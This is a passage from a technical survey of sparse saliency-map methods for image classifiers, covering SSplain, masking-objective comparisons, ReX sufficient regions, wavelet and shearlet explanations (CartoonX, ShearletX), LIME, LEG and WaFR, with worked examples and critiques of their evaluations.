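If M + U₁ and M + U₂ are both (1.2, 0.7, 0.4, −0.1) and the limit is two pixels, then M₁ is (1.2, 0.7, 0, 0) and M₂ is (1, 0.7, 0.4, 0). M₂ keeps the third pixel, which M₁ drops, so the following rounds have to find an M that compromises between the two copies and the classifier. The problem is not convex, so the algorithm is not guaranteed to find the best mask. The published algorithm also returns M rather than M₁ after a fixed number of rounds, so entries the limit rules out may be small instead of exactly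 zero.

The classifier uses the Inception architecture and follows an earlier design that had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy in each class) of 91%. It distinguishes severe, intermediate and no disease, as labeled by a committee of three experts. The developers used 5,561 images for training and 100 to test the maps. They ran 50 rounds of ADMM and set the limit at half the vessel pixels because stricter limits gave worse results.

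SSplain had better insertion and deletion curves for balanced accuracy than nine other methods: the simple gradient, the gradient multiplied by the image, integrated gradients, Guided Grad-CAM, DeepSHAP, KernelSHAP, LIME, occlusion and extremal perturbations. The pixels it ranked highest also formed longer connected stretches of vessel and better matched the most curved and widest vessels, although its objective has no term for curvature or width. According to the *Supplementary Material for SSplain*, SSplain took 30 seconds per image on average, compared with 222 for extremal perturbations and 28 for LIME.

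The L0 version did as well as the L1 version or slightly better, and their maps looked much the same. This comparison provides little evidence about the two penalties because the L1 limit was derived from the L0 limit. In every round, it equaled the sum of the α₀ largest values. For the example above, that sum is 1.9, and the L1 rule reaches it by subtracting about 0.13 from each entry, which gives roughly (1.07, 0.57, 0.27, 0) and keeps three pixels where the L0 rule keeps two. Similar curves are to be expected, since both tests use only the ranking and the two rules rank the surviving pixels identically in a single step.

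SSplain also did best on MNIST digits. On 500 images from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing, it had the best insertion curve, but occlusion and the gradient multiplied by the image did better on deletion. This is probably because SSplain's objective rewards a mask for being sufficient, which is close to what insertion measures, but has no term for what remains when the pixels it selects are removed, like the cat's second eye. Dabkowski and Gal's objective includes such a term.

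### How much the vessel restriction builds in

Restricting the map to vessels gives SSplain an advantage that does not depend on the classifier. Suppose vessels fill 10% of an image and the background is black. Inserting only the vessel pixels, in random order, restores the whole image after 10% of the insertion steps. Inserting all pixels in random order restores only a tenth of the vessels by then, because the other steps add black pixels to the black background. Marking background also worsens a method's curvature and width scores.

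Some evidence suggests that the restriction isn't the whole explanation. SSplain also matched the curved and wide vessels best when each method had restored the same share of the image's total brightness, so that black pixels didn't count. Multiplying the gradient by the image also rules out the background, yet this method did worse than extremal perturbations, which can mark any pixel, in all but the deletion test. Ranking the vessel pixels at random, or setting the background scores of the other nine maps to zero, would have been a more direct control.

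The supplementary material describes a test without the restriction, in which both SSplain and extremal perturbations started from a mask of ones and replaced masked-out pixels with black. SSplain still marked vessels, while extremal perturbations also marked background. Replacing a black pixel with black changes nothing, so the classifier's output can't guide either method where the image is already black. The marks on the background depend on how each optimiser handles its area limit, so they don't show what the classifier used.

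SSplain's maps also depend on the starting mask, which normally gives each pixel a value proportional to its brightness. When the developers started from equal values on all vessel pixels, the maps were less sparse and less smooth, and every measure got worse, even with 400 rounds instead of 50. The maps therefore partly reflect the brightness of the vessels as well as the classifier. In the main comparison, extremal perturbations did not start from a brightness-based mask.

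Restricting the map to vessels is still reasonable for a doctor who knows that only vessels matter, because the map leaves out nothing they need. In a segmented image, black means "no vessel", so it is a more natural filler than it is in a photograph. But the map can't show whether the classifier relies on something outside the vessels, such as a flaw in the segmentation, because the method excludes those areas from the start.

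### Which refinements helped

By 2020, researchers had proposed many variations of these methods and tested them in different ways. In *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, Phang, Park and Geras (2020) compared them within one framework. They trained a masking network for a ResNet-50 with L1 and total variation penalties and changed one design choice at a time. Their main measure was localisation error, the percentage of images in which a box around the mask fails to match a box a person drew around the object.

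Combining preservation and deletion worked better than using either alone, as Dabkowski and Gal had found. For deletion, making the classifier as undecided as possible worked better than lowering the probability of the true class. For a fixed classifier, the error was 35.7% with the first objective and 38.0% with the second. The average mask value was 35.5% with the first and 11.6% with the second, so the mask marked two thirds less of the image even though the classifier was the same.

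Elaborate fillers did not help much. The table compares blur and two neural inpainters with no filler, where hidden pixels are set to zero. For the retrained-classifier columns, Phang and colleagues kept training the classifier on masked images and used a pool of 30 of its past versions.

| Filler | Error, fixed classifier | Average mask value, fixed | Error, retrained classifiers | Average mask value, retrained |
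|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.1% | 37.8% | 33.2% | 46.4% |
| Blur | 36.2% | 36.5% | 34.2% | 42.8% |
| Contextual Attention inpainter | 39.4% | 42.4% | 33.6% | 46.7% |
| DFNet inpainter | 39.6% | 32.7% | 38.7% | 32.3% |

Forcing the masks to be zeros and ones also brought no major improvement. Besides the combined objective, the most helpful changes were retraining the classifier and giving the masking network access to only the classifier's later layers. With this setup, training on ten images per class gave an error within 0.7 points of the error after one pass through the full training set.

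Phang and colleagues point out that the retrained version looks for every region that some classifier might use, so it may be inadequate for explaining one particular classifier. The variant with the best scores is therefore the wrong one for a developer who wants to know why an existing network made a mistake.

Localisation error also has little to do with sufficiency. A seal's whiskers may be enough for the classifier, but a box around them would count as an error, since the human box surrounds the whole animal. Phang and colleagues chose the weight of the L1 penalty by this measure, so their masks are sized to match the boxes. The poor results for inpainting mean that inpainting doesn't help outline objects, but it may still help find what the classifier used.

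A measure closer to sufficiency has problems of its own. Dabkowski and Gal proposed cropping the image to the smallest rectangle around the mask, enlarging the crop and running the classifier on it:

score = log(area of the crop, at least 0.05) − log(class probability)

Lower scores are better on this measure, which uses cropping to avoid both fillers and adversarial masks. But Phang and colleagues found that a fixed central rectangle covering half of every image scored −0.09, better than the −0.03 of the best masking network in the same experiments. Photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, so a method can do well on this measure without using the classifier.

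### The size of a sufficient region

Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, measured sufficient regions for 15 networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They used ReX, a program that needs no gradients. ReX divides the image into four parts, blanks out every combination of them, and subdivides the parts whose combinations keep the original class. After repeating this from 20 different random divisions, it ranks the pixels by their estimated responsibility for the classification. It then adds them to a blank image in that order until the original class is the top prediction again.

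| Type of network (three of each) | Average share of the image needed |
|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2 | 5.0% to 8.1% |
| EVA | 5.4% to 7.0% |
| Vision Transformer | 9.9% to 15.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 13.4% to 14.4% |
| Inception | 23.0% to 25.0% |

For all 15 networks, the regions were larger on average when the classification was wrong. The largest difference in percentage points was for one of the ResNets, whose regions averaged 13.6% of the image when it was right and 18.7% when it was wrong. Classifiers apparently tend to draw on weaker evidence from more of the image when they make a mistake, but the sizes for right and wrong classifications may overlap too much for the size of a single region to reveal an error.

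These percentages are upper estimates, because finding the exact minimum is computationally intractable. They also depend on a lenient definition of "enough", in which the original class only has to rank first, even with a low probability, whereas Dabkowski and Gal required a confident classification. Some of the regions are so small that a person might not recognise the object in them.

The filler again affects the result. Kelly and colleagues set hidden pixels to zero, which makes nearly every test image unlike anything in the training data. They suggest that the size of a region reflects how well a network handles such images. An Inception network may need a quarter of the photograph because it uses more evidence, or because the blank surroundings affect it more. Repeating the measurement with blur or inpainting would help distinguish these explanations.

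Networks can also differ in which parts of an image they need. For one photograph of a seashell, most of the networks needed pixels near the top of the shell, while a ResNet-152 needed only a few pixels in a region that did not overlap with the one another network used. Trędowicz and colleagues also found, using optimised masks, that a Vision Transformer and a ConvNeXt often needed different regions, although the masks preserved their outputs about equally well. A single network may also have several sufficient regions in one image. In a photograph of a peacock, ReX found more than one region that was enough on its own to produce the label.

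## What changes when wavelets or shearlets are made sparse instead of pixels?

Smoothness constraints stop pixel masks from forming misleading patterns, but they also prevent the masks from separating details within a region. For example, a mask over a harp also keeps the player's hands. A research group in Munich therefore applies the mask to a wavelet or shearlet representation of the image instead.

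### What a wavelet transform does to an image

A wavelet transform replaces pixel values with averages and differences at several scales. The simplest version, the Haar transform, works on pairs. Take a row of four pixels, (9, 9, 1, 1). The first step replaces each pair with its average and half the difference between its two values. The averages are 9 and 1, and both differences are 0. The second step does the same to the two averages and gives 5 and 4. The row has become

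(5, 4, 0, 0)

which is the overall average, one coarse difference and two fine ones. The original is easy to recover, since 5 + 4 = 9 and 5 − 4 = 1.

Two non-zero coefficients describe this row exactly, although all four pixels are non-zero. The reduction is greater for longer rows. A row of 256 pixels with a single jump in brightness needs at most nine coefficients: the average and one difference at each of eight scales. Every difference that does not straddle the jump is zero. Keeping only nine pixels would leave the row almost blank.

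Deleting a pixel leaves a hole, but deleting the coarse difference coefficient from the row above blurs the row to (5, 5, 5, 5).

In two dimensions, each step turns the image into four smaller ones with half the width and height. One holds local averages, and the other three hold horizontal, vertical and diagonal details. The next step repeats this on the averages. At the fifth scale, one Haar coefficient covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels, so a single number can describe 1,024 pixels of even sky. Most photographs are roughly "cartoon-like", the mathematical term for pictures made of smooth areas and sharp edges.

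### Rate-distortion explanation

The Munich methods are forms of rate-distortion explanation, which Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) introduced for pixels in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*. Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) generalized it to other representations of the input in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions*. The name comes from lossy compression theory, which studies how few numbers one can store (the rate) for a given amount of damage to the picture (the distortion). In rate-distortion explanation, the distortion is instead the change in the classifier's output.

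Let h be the list of coefficients that describe an image x, and f the transform that turns coefficients back into pixels. A mask s keeps some coefficients, and random values v replace the others:

y = f(s × h + (1 − s) × v)

The task is to keep few coefficients and still hold the output Φ close to the original:

minimise the average over v of d(Φ(x), Φ(y)), subject to ‖s‖₀ ≤ ℓ

Each entry of s is 0 or 1, ‖s‖₀ is the number of 1s, and d measures the distortion, for example as the squared change in the probability of the predicted class. If the coefficients are the pixels, this is a preservation game with a hard limit on the number of pixels kept and random values in place of the rest.

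Macdonald and colleagues posed the problem the other way round, as a search for the smallest set that keeps the distortion below a limit. They proved that no efficient method can be relied on to find a set much smaller than the whole input. In practice, researchers let the mask take values between 0 and 1 and replace the limit with an L1 penalty:

minimise the average over v of d(Φ(x), Φ(y)) + λ‖s‖₁

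Gradient descent can then find an approximate solution. *Interpretable Neural Networks with Frank-Wolfe* (2021) also uses continuous masks but limits their total size directly, which controls the sparsity more precisely than λ does.

How sparse an explanation can be depends on how the input is represented. Suppose that a classifier of points on a plane uses only a point's direction from the centre. Explaining its decision requires both numbers in horizontal and vertical coordinates, but only the angle in polar coordinates. The choice of representation f therefore determines which explanations can be short.

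### CartoonX, from transform to picture

CartoonX, which Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) presented in *Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers*, applies this method to wavelet coefficients. In their experiments it worked as follows:

1. Compute the wavelet transform of a 256 by 256 pixel image at five scales, using a smoother wavelet than Haar's (Daubechies 3). Give every coefficient a mask value of 1, shared by the three colour channels.
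2. Draw 64 sets of random coefficients. At each scale, the noise has the same mean and spread as the image's own coefficients.
3. Mix the image's coefficients with each random set as the mask dictates, transform the results back into pixels, and run the classifier on all 64.
4. Average the distortion, add the L1 penalty, and change the mask slightly to lower the total. Repeat from step 2, for 2,000 rounds in all.
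5. Multiply the final mask by the coefficients of a grey version of the image, transform the result back into pixels, and display it.

Kolek and colleagues used values of λk from 20 to 80, where k is the number of mask entries. The penalty is λk times the average mask value. A squared change in probability is at most 1, so with that measure an empty mask has a total loss of at most 1, and the best mask's loss cannot be higher. The best mask's average value is therefore at most 5% when λk is 20 and 1.25% when it is 80. For the pixel version, they used λk values from 3 to 20, which allow averages of up to 33% and 5%, respectively.

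CartoonX's search is slow, taking 45 seconds for one image on a small network even with only 16 random sets per round. The pixel version took 34 seconds, and integrated gradients took about half a second.

### A sparse mask with a full picture

CartoonX's sparse mask usually produces a picture that is not sparse. In the four-pixel row, keeping only the average gives (5, 5, 5, 5), so a mask with an L0 count of 1 produces a picture with an L0 count of 4. The Gini index of the displayed picture would therefore be a poor guide to how many coefficients the classifier needed.

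Kolek and colleagues warn against reading the picture as a heat map, because its brightness comes from the object, and a black object stays black however much it matters. They suggest looking at the detail instead. Large smooth areas take few coefficients and fine edges take many, so an edge that remains despite the penalty probably matters to the classifier. Where the picture is blurred, the classifier could do without the detail. In a photograph of a sports car, CartoonX blurred out another vehicle and some dogs. In one of a basketball player, it blurred the crowd and kept the player and the basket.

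This reading is incomplete because the algorithm treats dropped coefficients differently during the search and in the display. The search replaces them with noise, while the display sets them to zero. Coefficients that were already close to zero therefore look the same in the picture whether the mask kept them or not. If a classifier relies on a surface being smooth, the mask has to keep those coefficients to prevent noise from replacing them, but the picture looks the same as if the method had discarded all the fine detail in a smooth area.

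The search also never runs the classifier on the displayed picture, because that picture is grey and contains no noise. Kolek and colleagues describe the picture as sufficient to retain the classifier's decision. Running the classifier on it would test this directly.

### What CartoonX found

The most striking examples are mistakes by MobileNetV3-Small, a compact network. It labelled a man holding a dog "diaper", and in the CartoonX picture he appears to hold a baby. It labelled a dog on a leopard-patterned chair "Egyptian cat", and in the picture the dog's head joins part of the chair, which looks something like a cat's body. These hypotheses are attractive, but they depend on what a viewer recognises in a simplified picture. Kolek and colleagues also show failures that are hard to interpret, and note that other methods did little better on most of those images.

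In a test on 100 random ImageNet photographs, the coefficients with the highest mask values were kept and the rest were randomised. CartoonX reached low distortion with a smaller share of coefficients than the pixel-based methods, including integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME. It also had lower distortion and a sparser mask than the pixel version at every λ tested.

CartoonX has two advantages in this test. It optimises almost exactly what the test measures, and a well-chosen wavelet coefficient captures more of the image than a pixel does, whatever the classifier. The researchers found that randomly chosen coefficients did no better than randomly chosen pixels, but this does not rule out the second advantage, because most wavelet coefficients are close to zero and a random choice mostly picks those. A stronger baseline would keep the largest coefficients, as image compression does,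 without using the classifier. Any lead over that baseline would be due to the explanation rather than the wavelets.

The maps were less sensitive to λ than pixel masks were, and the choice of distortion measure had no visible effect. But replacing dropped coefficients with zeros instead of noise made the pictures much less meaningful, and the Haar wavelet produced pictures built from large squares. Kolek and colleagues avoided inpainting because it would have made the mask depend on the inpainter as well.

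### Why shearlets describe edges better

An edge in a photograph is a curve. Wavelets cover roughly square areas, so tracing the curve finely takes many small ones placed end to end. Shearlets are elongated, and a shear (the distortion that turns a square into a leaning parallelogram) tilts them to follow the edge. If the image is 1 unit wide, a shearlet at scale *a* is about *a* wide and √*a* long. When *a* is 1/256, the shearlet is about 1/16 long, so 16 of them can cover an edge as long as the image's width, compared with 256 wavelets of the same width.

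Alberti, Felisi and Güleken (2026) report in *On the sample complexity of Fourier compressed sensing* that, for cartoon-like images, the squared error of the best approximation with N coefficients falls as 1/N for wavelets and almost as fast as 1/N² for shearlets. Cutting the squared error to a hundredth therefore takes 100 times as many wavelets but only about ten times as many shearlets. Shearlets also needed far fewer coefficients in their experiments on computer-generated pictures of discs.

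That advantage does not necessarily carry over to other tasks. When Alberti and colleagues reconstructed the same pictures from incomplete frequency measurements, shearlets only about halved the number of measurements needed.

Shearlet systems are also highly redundant. A standard wavelet transform has about as many coefficients as the image has pixels, or 65,536 for a 256 by 256 image. The shearlet transform that the Munich group uses has 49 times as many, about 3.2 million. Keeping 1% of them leaves about 32,000 coefficients, so percentages of retained shearlet coefficients and retained pixels are not comparable.

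### ShearletX and its second penalty

Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation*, criticise CartoonX on several grounds. Its pictures contain blurry areas that are hard to interpret, and wavelets represent edges inefficiently. The earlier paper had also not compared CartoonX with smooth pixel masks, such as those of Fong and colleagues, and they saw no clear advantage over them. Their own method, ShearletX, looks for a mask m that solves

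maximise (average class probability) − λ₁‖m‖₁ − λ₂‖picture‖₁

where the picture is the image rebuilt from the masked shearlet coefficients alone, and the average is over random replacements for the dropped ones.

The last term, the spatial penalty, is the L1 norm of the picture's pixel values, and it directly penalizes the blur. In the four-pixel row, the blurred version (5, 5, 5, 5) uses only one coefficient, but its spatial penalty is 20λ₂. A smooth area therefore turns black unless the classification depends on it. The displayed picture becomes sparse in pixels as well, which CartoonX never required. The penalty is also larger for bright areas than for dark ones, so a white object has to contribute more to the class probability than a black one to stay in the picture.

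Adding the same penalty to CartoonX gives WaveletX. In the paper's examples, WaveletX is much clearer than CartoonX, so a good part of the improvement comes from the penalty. Using shearlets instead of wavelets makes the edges crisper. ShearletX also displays colour, keeping the brown of a foxhound's head and the green of a frog where these mattered for the classification.

### Artefacts as edges that were not there

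Researchers had long described misleading patterns in pixel masks as artefacts without defining the term. Kolek and colleagues define an artefact as an edge that appears in the explanation but not in the original image. A pixel mask can easily create one by keeping half of a smooth wall and removing the rest. In their example, a mask without smoothness constraints produced a barn that was not in the photograph.

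Masking shearlet coefficients provably cannot create new edges in an idealised image with unlimited resolution. At finer and finer scales, the coefficients of shearlets aligned with an edge shrink slowly, while coefficients everywhere else shrink faster than any power of the scale. Multiplying a coefficient by a mask value between 0 and 1 cannot make it larger, so a place without an edge cannot acquire the slow decay that marks one. A similar theorem covers WaveletX.

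The shearlet proof assumes without justification that transforming the masked picture again returns exactly the masked coefficients, which is generally false for a redundant system. For example, a redundant system could store a number x as two copies, (x, x), and rebuild it as their average. Masking the second copy gives (x, 0), which rebuilds to x/2, and storing that again gives (x/2, x/2), not (x, 0). The conclusion may well still hold, because shearlets that overlap strongly have similar positions and directions, but the published argument does not establish it.

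Real images also have a finest scale, so the theorems apply only approximately. For example, the Haar transform of (9, 9, 9, 1) has an average of 7, a coarse difference of 2 and fine differences of 0 and 4. Deleting the fine difference of 4 gives (9, 9, 5, 5), which has an edge between the second and third pixels, where the original was flat.

For this reason, the researchers also measure artefacts. Their hallucination score is the number of edge pixels that appear only in the explanation, divided by the number of edge pixels in the original. This catches edges that a mask adds, but not shapes that it creates by removing edges. For example, removing two strokes from the figure 8 on a digital clock leaves a 3, and almost every remaining edge was in the original. The cat made from a dog and a chair could be a shape that the optimiser created this way because it triggers the class, or it could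 be what the classifier responded to in the full photograph. One test would be to run the method to preserve an unrelated class. If it could produce an equally convincing picture for that class, the cat picture would be weak evidence about the mistake.

### The comparison with smooth pixel masks

To compare explanations of different sizes, Kolek and colleagues propose the conciseness-preciseness score:

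score = (share of the class probability retained) / (share of the image's information retained)

Two of the three measures of information use the method's own representation of the image, whether pixels, wavelets or shearlets. One is the L1 norm of the coefficients, and the other is an entropy-based estimate of how many coefficients the image is effectively spread over. The third measure is the L1 norm of the pixel values, whatever the method.

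They computed the scores for 500 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-18 and reported them as scatter plots. The smooth masks in the main comparison kept 20% of the image. The times are for one image on MobileNetV3-Small.

| Method | Artificial edges | Conciseness-preciseness | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth pixel mask | almost none | below ShearletX on all three measures | 11.6 s |
| WaveletX | few | below ShearletX on all three measures | 8.0 s |
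| ShearletX | few, slightly fewer than WaveletX | high on all three measures | 54.3 s |
| Pixel mask without smoothness | very many | highest on the entropy measure | not reported |

The advantage over smooth masks held when those masks kept 5% or 10% of the image, and on MobileNetV3-Small. ShearletX seems to retain the class while keeping less of the image, but it creates slightly more artificial edges. In a photograph of a child playing a harp, it kept the harp and removed the child, which suggests that the classifier could recognise the instrument without the player.

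The score favours ShearletX in one respect, though, because ShearletX's objective rewards a high class probability and penalises the L1 norm of the pixels, which are the numerator and denominator of the third version of the score. A smooth mask of fixed area can't trade one against the other. A ratio can also be high for an explanation that retains little of the class probability. Keeping 90% of the probability with 10% of the information scores 9, while keeping 20% of the probability with 2% of the information scores 10, although the classifier would probably no longer choose the class. Comparing the retained probability at equal amounts of information would be more informative.

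Ties are again a problem in insertion and deletion tests, because most of the mask is zero. On 50 photographs, inserting shearlet coefficients in order of mask value initially raised the class probability faster than inserting pixels did for the other methods, but the probability collapsed once the selected coefficients ran out. Kolek and colleagues also tried weaker penalties and ranked pixels by their magnitude in the ShearletX picture, which gave the best insertion curves on two of three networks and competitive deletion curves.

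Someone using ShearletX has to choose a transform, a noise distribution and two penalty weights. Kolek and colleagues used λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 2 for ShearletX, but λ₂ = 10 for WaveletX, and mention that many other combinations are possible. With smooth pixel masks, the user chooses only an area, and most people can read an outlined region without knowing what a coefficient is, so these masks are more practical for locating an object. ShearletX is more useful for finding which texture or edge within a region the classifier needed.

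### Later uses of wavelets

*An Explainable Attention Model for Cervical Precancer Risk Classification using Colposcopic Images* (2024) compared CartoonX with Grad-CAM, LIME and the pixel version of rate-distortion explanation, using a classifier that separated high-risk from low-risk photographs. The pixel version sometimes marked areas nowhere near the cervix. CartoonX's pictures centred on it, and the researchers judged them the most relevant by looking at a handful of images. The pictures looked medically plausible, but the classifier could still have relied on something else. The researchers set λ to 285 for CartoonX and 4 for the pixel version, so settings from ImageNet photographs may not transfer to other images.

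Wavelets can help even without a sparse mask. In *One Wave To Explain Them All*, Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues (2024) use one backward pass to compute the derivative of the class score with respect to each wavelet coefficient. They then apply the same averaging as SmoothGrad or integrated gradients. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the integrated version scored 0.447 on insertion and 0.049 on deletion, compared with 0.113 on both for ordinary integrated gradients and 0.364 and 0.303 for Grad-CAM. The method has no sparsity penalty, so sparsity cannot explain the improvement. The comparison did not include CartoonX or ShearletX.

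Adding up the scores at each scale also shows which scales a classifier relies on, which a pixel map does not show. Kasmi and colleagues found that an ordinary ResNet relied more on fine scales than adversarially trained ones did, in line with earlier research on robustness. They caution that the choice of wavelet determines which structures a wavelet map highlights.

*RW-Net* (2025) adapts CartoonX's sparse wavelet mask for a different purpose, to train a classifier of three-dimensional point clouds from a few examples.

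*A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia, 2026) uses wavelets to describe the map instead of the image. Its method, WaFR, divides the image into 16 by 16 patches, hides random groups of them and estimates how much each patch contributes to the score. It can build the map from individual patches, from Haar coefficients of the patch grid, or from both. An L1 penalty, which gives patches half the weight of Haar coefficients, favours the description with the smaller penalty. For a block of 4 by 4 patches aligned with the grid, each contributing 1, the penalty is 8 with patches and 10 with Haar coefficients. For a block of 8 by 8, it is 32 with patches and 16 with Haar coefficients. Small spots therefore tend to appear as patches and large areas as Haar coefficients, without a separate smoothness term. The penalty leaves many patches tied at zero, so WaFR adds a dense estimate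 with a weight of 0.15 to rank them.

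## Can a sparse linear model over regions or concepts explain a decision?

Wavelet masks can isolate an edge or a texture, but people usually explain what they see in larger units, such as an ear or a wheel. Several methods describe an image by a limited number of such units and fit a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from them. The units can be regions of the image, or features and concepts detected in it. If most of the model's weights are zero, the units with nonzero weights form a short explanation, and plotting those weights on the image gives a sparse map.

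### LIME and its regions

The best-known of these methods is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed to work with any classifier. For images, it has four steps:

1. Divide the image into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar colour.
2. Make many copies of the image, grey out a random set of superpixels in each, and run the classifier on them.
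3. Give each copy a weight π, which is larger the more the copy resembles the original.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from the superpixels that are visible.

The last step solves

minimise Σᵢ πᵢ (yᵢ − β₀ − β·zᵢ)², with at most K non-zero entries in β

where yᵢ is the output for copy i, and zᵢ has a 1 for each visible superpixel and a 0 for each hidden one. Trying every set of K superpixels would take too long, so Ribeiro and colleagues select them with the lasso, which is regression with an L1 penalty. They start with a penalty strong enough to make every entry of β zero and relax it until K superpixels have entered the model. They then refit those K by ordinary least squares, which undoes the shrinkage that the penalty causes. With K set to 10, explaining one prediction of Google's Inception network took about ten minutes.

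In the earlier cat example, the probability of "cat" is 0.9 if eye A or eye B is visible and 0.1 otherwise. If each region is visible in half of the copies, the average output is 0.9 when A is visible and 0.5 when it is hidden, so A gets a weight of 0.4, and so does B. The linear model therefore credits both eyes, whereas the smallest sufficient mask includes only one. But the linear model predicts a probability of 1.1 when both eyes are visible, because it adds both weights even though the second eye doesn't change the classifier's output. With K = 1, LIME also keeps only one eye, and random variation in the copies determines which.

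Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear model may be unfaithful where the classifier is highly non-linear, and suggest reporting how well the linear model fits the altered copies. They also point out that superpixels cannot explain a decision based on a property with no particular location, such as labelling a photograph "retro" because it is sepia-toned.

### Why two runs of LIME can disagree

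*What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) analyses LIME's default settings, which use ridge regression rather than the lasso. Ridge regression's squared penalty rarely gives exact zeros, so the sparsity comes from the display, which usually highlights only the five superpixels with the largest positive weights.

This may change the selection less than one would expect. The software decides whether to hide each superpixel by a separate coin flip, so the superpixels are independent of one another, and the lasso selects roughly those with the largest weights anyway. The difference between the two approaches becomes important when the units are correlated, as concepts usually are.

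The coin flips also make LIME less local than its name suggests. With 100 superpixels, about 95% of the copies hide between 40 and 60 of them, so the linear model mostly describes how the classifier responds to half-hidden images. The 2016 procedure varied the number of visible superpixels, so some copies were closer to the original.

Because the copies are random, a second run can highlight different superpixels. Suppose two superpixels have true weights of 0.05 and 0.04, and the outputs vary around the linear model with a standard deviation of 0.2. With the default 1,000 copies, equally weighted, each estimated weight has a standard error of about 0.013, and the two superpixels are ranked in the wrong order in more than a quarter of runs. If the map can highlight only one of them, a change in their order changes the map.

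Garreau and Mardaoui prove that the weights converge as the number of copies grows. Their bound on the number needed is far too large to be practical, because it contains the seventh power of the number of superpixels and, at the default settings, a factor of e⁶⁴. In an experiment with handwritten digits, though, five runs of 1,000 copies each gave weights close to the theoretical ones.

They also derive what the weights settle down to. If all copies count equally, the weight of superpixel j is

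βⱼ = 2 × (average output when j is visible − average output overall)

If a detector returns 1 only when a complete shape is visible, and the shape covers p superpixels, the linear model gives each of those superpixels a weight of 1/2ᵖ⁻¹. With five superpixels, each weight is 1/16, even though hiding any one of them changes the output from 1 to 0. A sparsity threshold could easily remove all five.

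The regions themselves cause problems that more copies do not fix. By default, LIME's software replaces a hidden superpixel with its average colour, so a uniform patch of sky barely changes and gets a weight near zero even if the classifier depends on it. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* also uses inpainting to fill hidden regions in LIME. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) found that the selected regions varied strongly with the algorithm used to divide the image into superpixels.

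### An estimator with a guarantee

Luo, Barut and Jin (2021), in *Statistically Consistent Saliency Estimation*, object that most saliency methods never define the quantity they are trying to estimate. They define theirs as the linearly estimated gradient (LEG), the map g that minimises

average over z of (f(x₀ + z) − f(x₀) − g·z)²

Here f is the classifier's output, x₀ is the image and z is random noise from a chosen distribution. The LEG is the best linear approximation of the classifier within the range of the noise around the image. With independent Gaussian noise, it behaves much like SmoothGrad but needs only the classifier's outputs, not its gradients.

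Estimating every entry separately takes a great many runs of the classifier. Luo and colleagues therefore assume that the true map consists of a few uniform areas, and look for the map with the lowest total variation that agrees with the observed outputs:

minimise ‖Dg‖₁, subject to ‖(D⁺)ᵀ(b − Σg)‖∞ ≤ L

D computes the differences between neighbouring entries, and D⁺ is its pseudo-inverse. The vector b is the average, over noise samples, of the noise times the change in output it caused, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise. With unlimited data, b would equal Σg for the true map g, so L allows for sampling error. The problem is a linear programme, and an ordinary computer solved it for a 28 by 28 grid in under three seconds.

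Luo and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches the true LEG as the number of runs grows. Ignoring logarithms, the number of runs needed grows as s × √N, where N is the number of entries and s is the number of neighbouring pairs that differ in the true map. A 28 by 28 grid has 1,512 neighbouring pairs. If all of them differ, the method needs about 15 times as many runs as it does when 100 differ.

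The guarantee requires a specific value of L and noise that varies enough in the relevant directions. It holds only up to a constant added to every entry of the map, though this shift was almost absent in the experiments. Luo and colleagues found the theoretical L too conservative and used a rule of thumb instead, so the theorem does not directly cover the maps they show. The theorem guarantees a good estimate of the LEG, whose value changes with the noise, but it does not establish that the LEG is a good explanation.

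The maps were tested on 500 ImageNet photographs with a VGG-19 network, using patches of 8 by 8 pixels as the units. The highest-ranked pixels were masked first, and the score is the percentage of the image that had to be masked before the predicted class changed, so lower is better. KernelSHAP is another method that fits a linear model to images with hidden regions.

| How pixels were masked | LEG, no penalty | LEG, total variation | KernelSHAP | LIME |
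|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness shifted by 100 | 16.3% | 17.0% | 25.1% | 26.9% |
| Black | 6.2% | 5.6% | 5.9% | 11.1% |
| Average colour | 11.8% | 11.6% | 7.4% | 16.1% |
| Random noise | 6.9% | 6.8% | 6.0% | 8.4% |

The total variation penalty made the maps easier to read but hardly changed how well they ranked the pixels. The best method depended on the masking. LIME did worse than both versions of LEG throughout, but it used superpixels instead of patches, which may partly explain the difference.

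### Regression on gigapixel images

A microscope slide can contain billions of pixels, and a tumour may occupy a tiny fraction of them. If the regions are large, the tumour disappears inside one of them, and if they are small, there are too many to test. WaFR, the method of Danese and colleagues that combines patches with Haar coefficients, handles large images by searching before it fits the regression:

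1. Divide the image into 16 squares. Replace each in turn with a very coarse version of itself and record how much the class score changes.
2. Split a square into quarters if its effect is more than 25% of the largest at that level. Repeat until the squares are 8 pixels wide or, on slides, the size of one of the classifier's own 224-pixel patches.
3. Fit the L1 regression on the 16 by 16 grid, as for smaller images, but with only 127 random masks. Cross-validation chooses the strength of the penalty.
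4. Rank the small squares that the search found first, then everything else by the regression.

On slides of lymph nodes with 1.0 to 5.5 billion pixels, WaFR needed a median of 176 runs of the classifier. On the slides with tumours, WaFR ranked a random tumour patch above a random patch from its surroundings 94.9% of the time, compared with 92.2% for h-Shap, another hierarchical search, and 79.7% for the next best method that uses only the classifier's outputs. On one slide, WaFR took 6.3 seconds and h-Shap took 255. Grad-CAM, which uses the network's internals, did better than WaFR both at locating tumours and on deletion.

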